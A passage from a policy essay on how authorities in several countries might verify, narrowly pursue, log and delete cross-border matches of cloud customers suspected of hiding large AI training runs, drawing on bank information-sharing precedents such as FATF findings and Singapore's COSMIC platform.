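If the system names the invented developer, the match would not prove wrongdoing. Renting computing in three countries is not an offence, the developer may have used the total for several smaller models, and the match itself may be wrong.

Each authority should first check the match against its own records, including the registration number, owner and billing details. It should also make sure that the customer is not a reseller and recalculate the FLOP from the chip-hours. These checks require no new data from abroad, and the authority can drop the match if they reveal an obvious mistake.

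The experience of British banks shows why this step is necessary. A 2023 law made it easier for them to warn each other about customers. According to FATF, six institutions have since reported that 65 per cent of the investigations these warnings triggered led to action to reduce risk. The other 35 per cent did not, even though the warnings came from people who had looked at the customer rather than from an automatic match.

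### Asking for no more than necessary

If the match is confirmed, A can send B a legal request about this one customer. A might ask only for the chip-hours, dates and type of accelerator used between January and March. If the dates do not overlap with or follow on from those in A, the developer probably did not train one model in both countries, and A does not need to ask for more.

A narrow request can still uncover a large network. In one British case, a bank warned another about one customer who had deposited large amounts of cash. The second bank discovered a network that had moved over £10 million. The bank restricted more than £1 million and sent seven further warnings to other institutions.

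The authorities should name contact persons and set deadlines for replies in advance. FATF found that cross-border partnerships with such arrangements answered faster and achieved better results. It also reports that a court might reject shared information as evidence if nobody can show how it was obtained and handled. The United States and some European countries said they could not transfer certain material without a court order or a formal request for legal assistance. Investigators should therefore use a match to help decide what to ask for, but not to get around the conditions for a search or seizure.

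### Protecting the customer and the investigation

If the developer learns of the match too early, it could move its training run or delete evidence. Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* reports the same argument against telling customers that they are on COSMIC's list. The authority should therefore be careful about asking the provider for more data, because the provider might warn the developer. The authority could ask about several customers at once, but that would expose uninvolved companies to suspicion.

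The secrecy must end before anyone punishes a company, so that the company can answer the accusation. The authorities could, for example, limit it to 90 days and require a judge to approve any extension. If the only problem is a missing report on a training run, the simplest solution may be to ask the developer for the report.

Providers must not drop a customer just because of a match. The Edge Singapore quotes a similar warning that a bank should not end a relationship solely because of what it learns on the COSMIC platform. But FATF found that banks in several countries had dropped customers solely because of an alert, instead of monitoring them more closely. South Africa encourages banks to talk to investigators before they act, and cloud providers could do the same.

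If a provider wrongly suspended the developer's 24,000 chips in A for a week, the developer would lose about $8 million worth of computing at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer really was hiding something, it might respond by moving to a country that keeps no register, and the authorities would lose track of it.

### Logging, correcting and deleting

For every run, each authority should log who approved it, which version of the software and register it used, what output it received, who saw the names and what they decided. Without this log, a company cannot effectively challenge a decision, and an auditor cannot check whether somebody ran extra queries. But a log containing names would be a second register that thieves could steal, so the authority should give each match a case number and keep the names in a separate file that fewer people can open.

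If a match proves false, the authority must tell everyone who received it. Both sides should also mark the two records as belonging to different companies, or the same false match will come back every quarter. If an error in a register caused the match, the authority should correct it, commit to the new version and record the reason. It should also keep the old commitment, because overwriting it would make an honest correction look the same as tampering.

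Deletion rules also need to be the same in all three countries. FATF found that some states set strict deletion dates while others have vague policies, so a recipient may be unable to keep the promises the sender made to its citizens. Typical reasons for deleting data are an expired purpose, an investigation that clears the person, or a member's departure from the partnership. France's register of bank accounts suspected of fraud, launched in May 2026, keeps its entries for 13 months and contains no names.

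A and B might delete false matches as soon as they have corrected them, and unconfirmed ones after 90 days. Each would keep only a note in its own register to stop a false match from recurring. But B cannot check whether A has deleted its copy, so B should approve only outputs that it could accept A keeping permanently.
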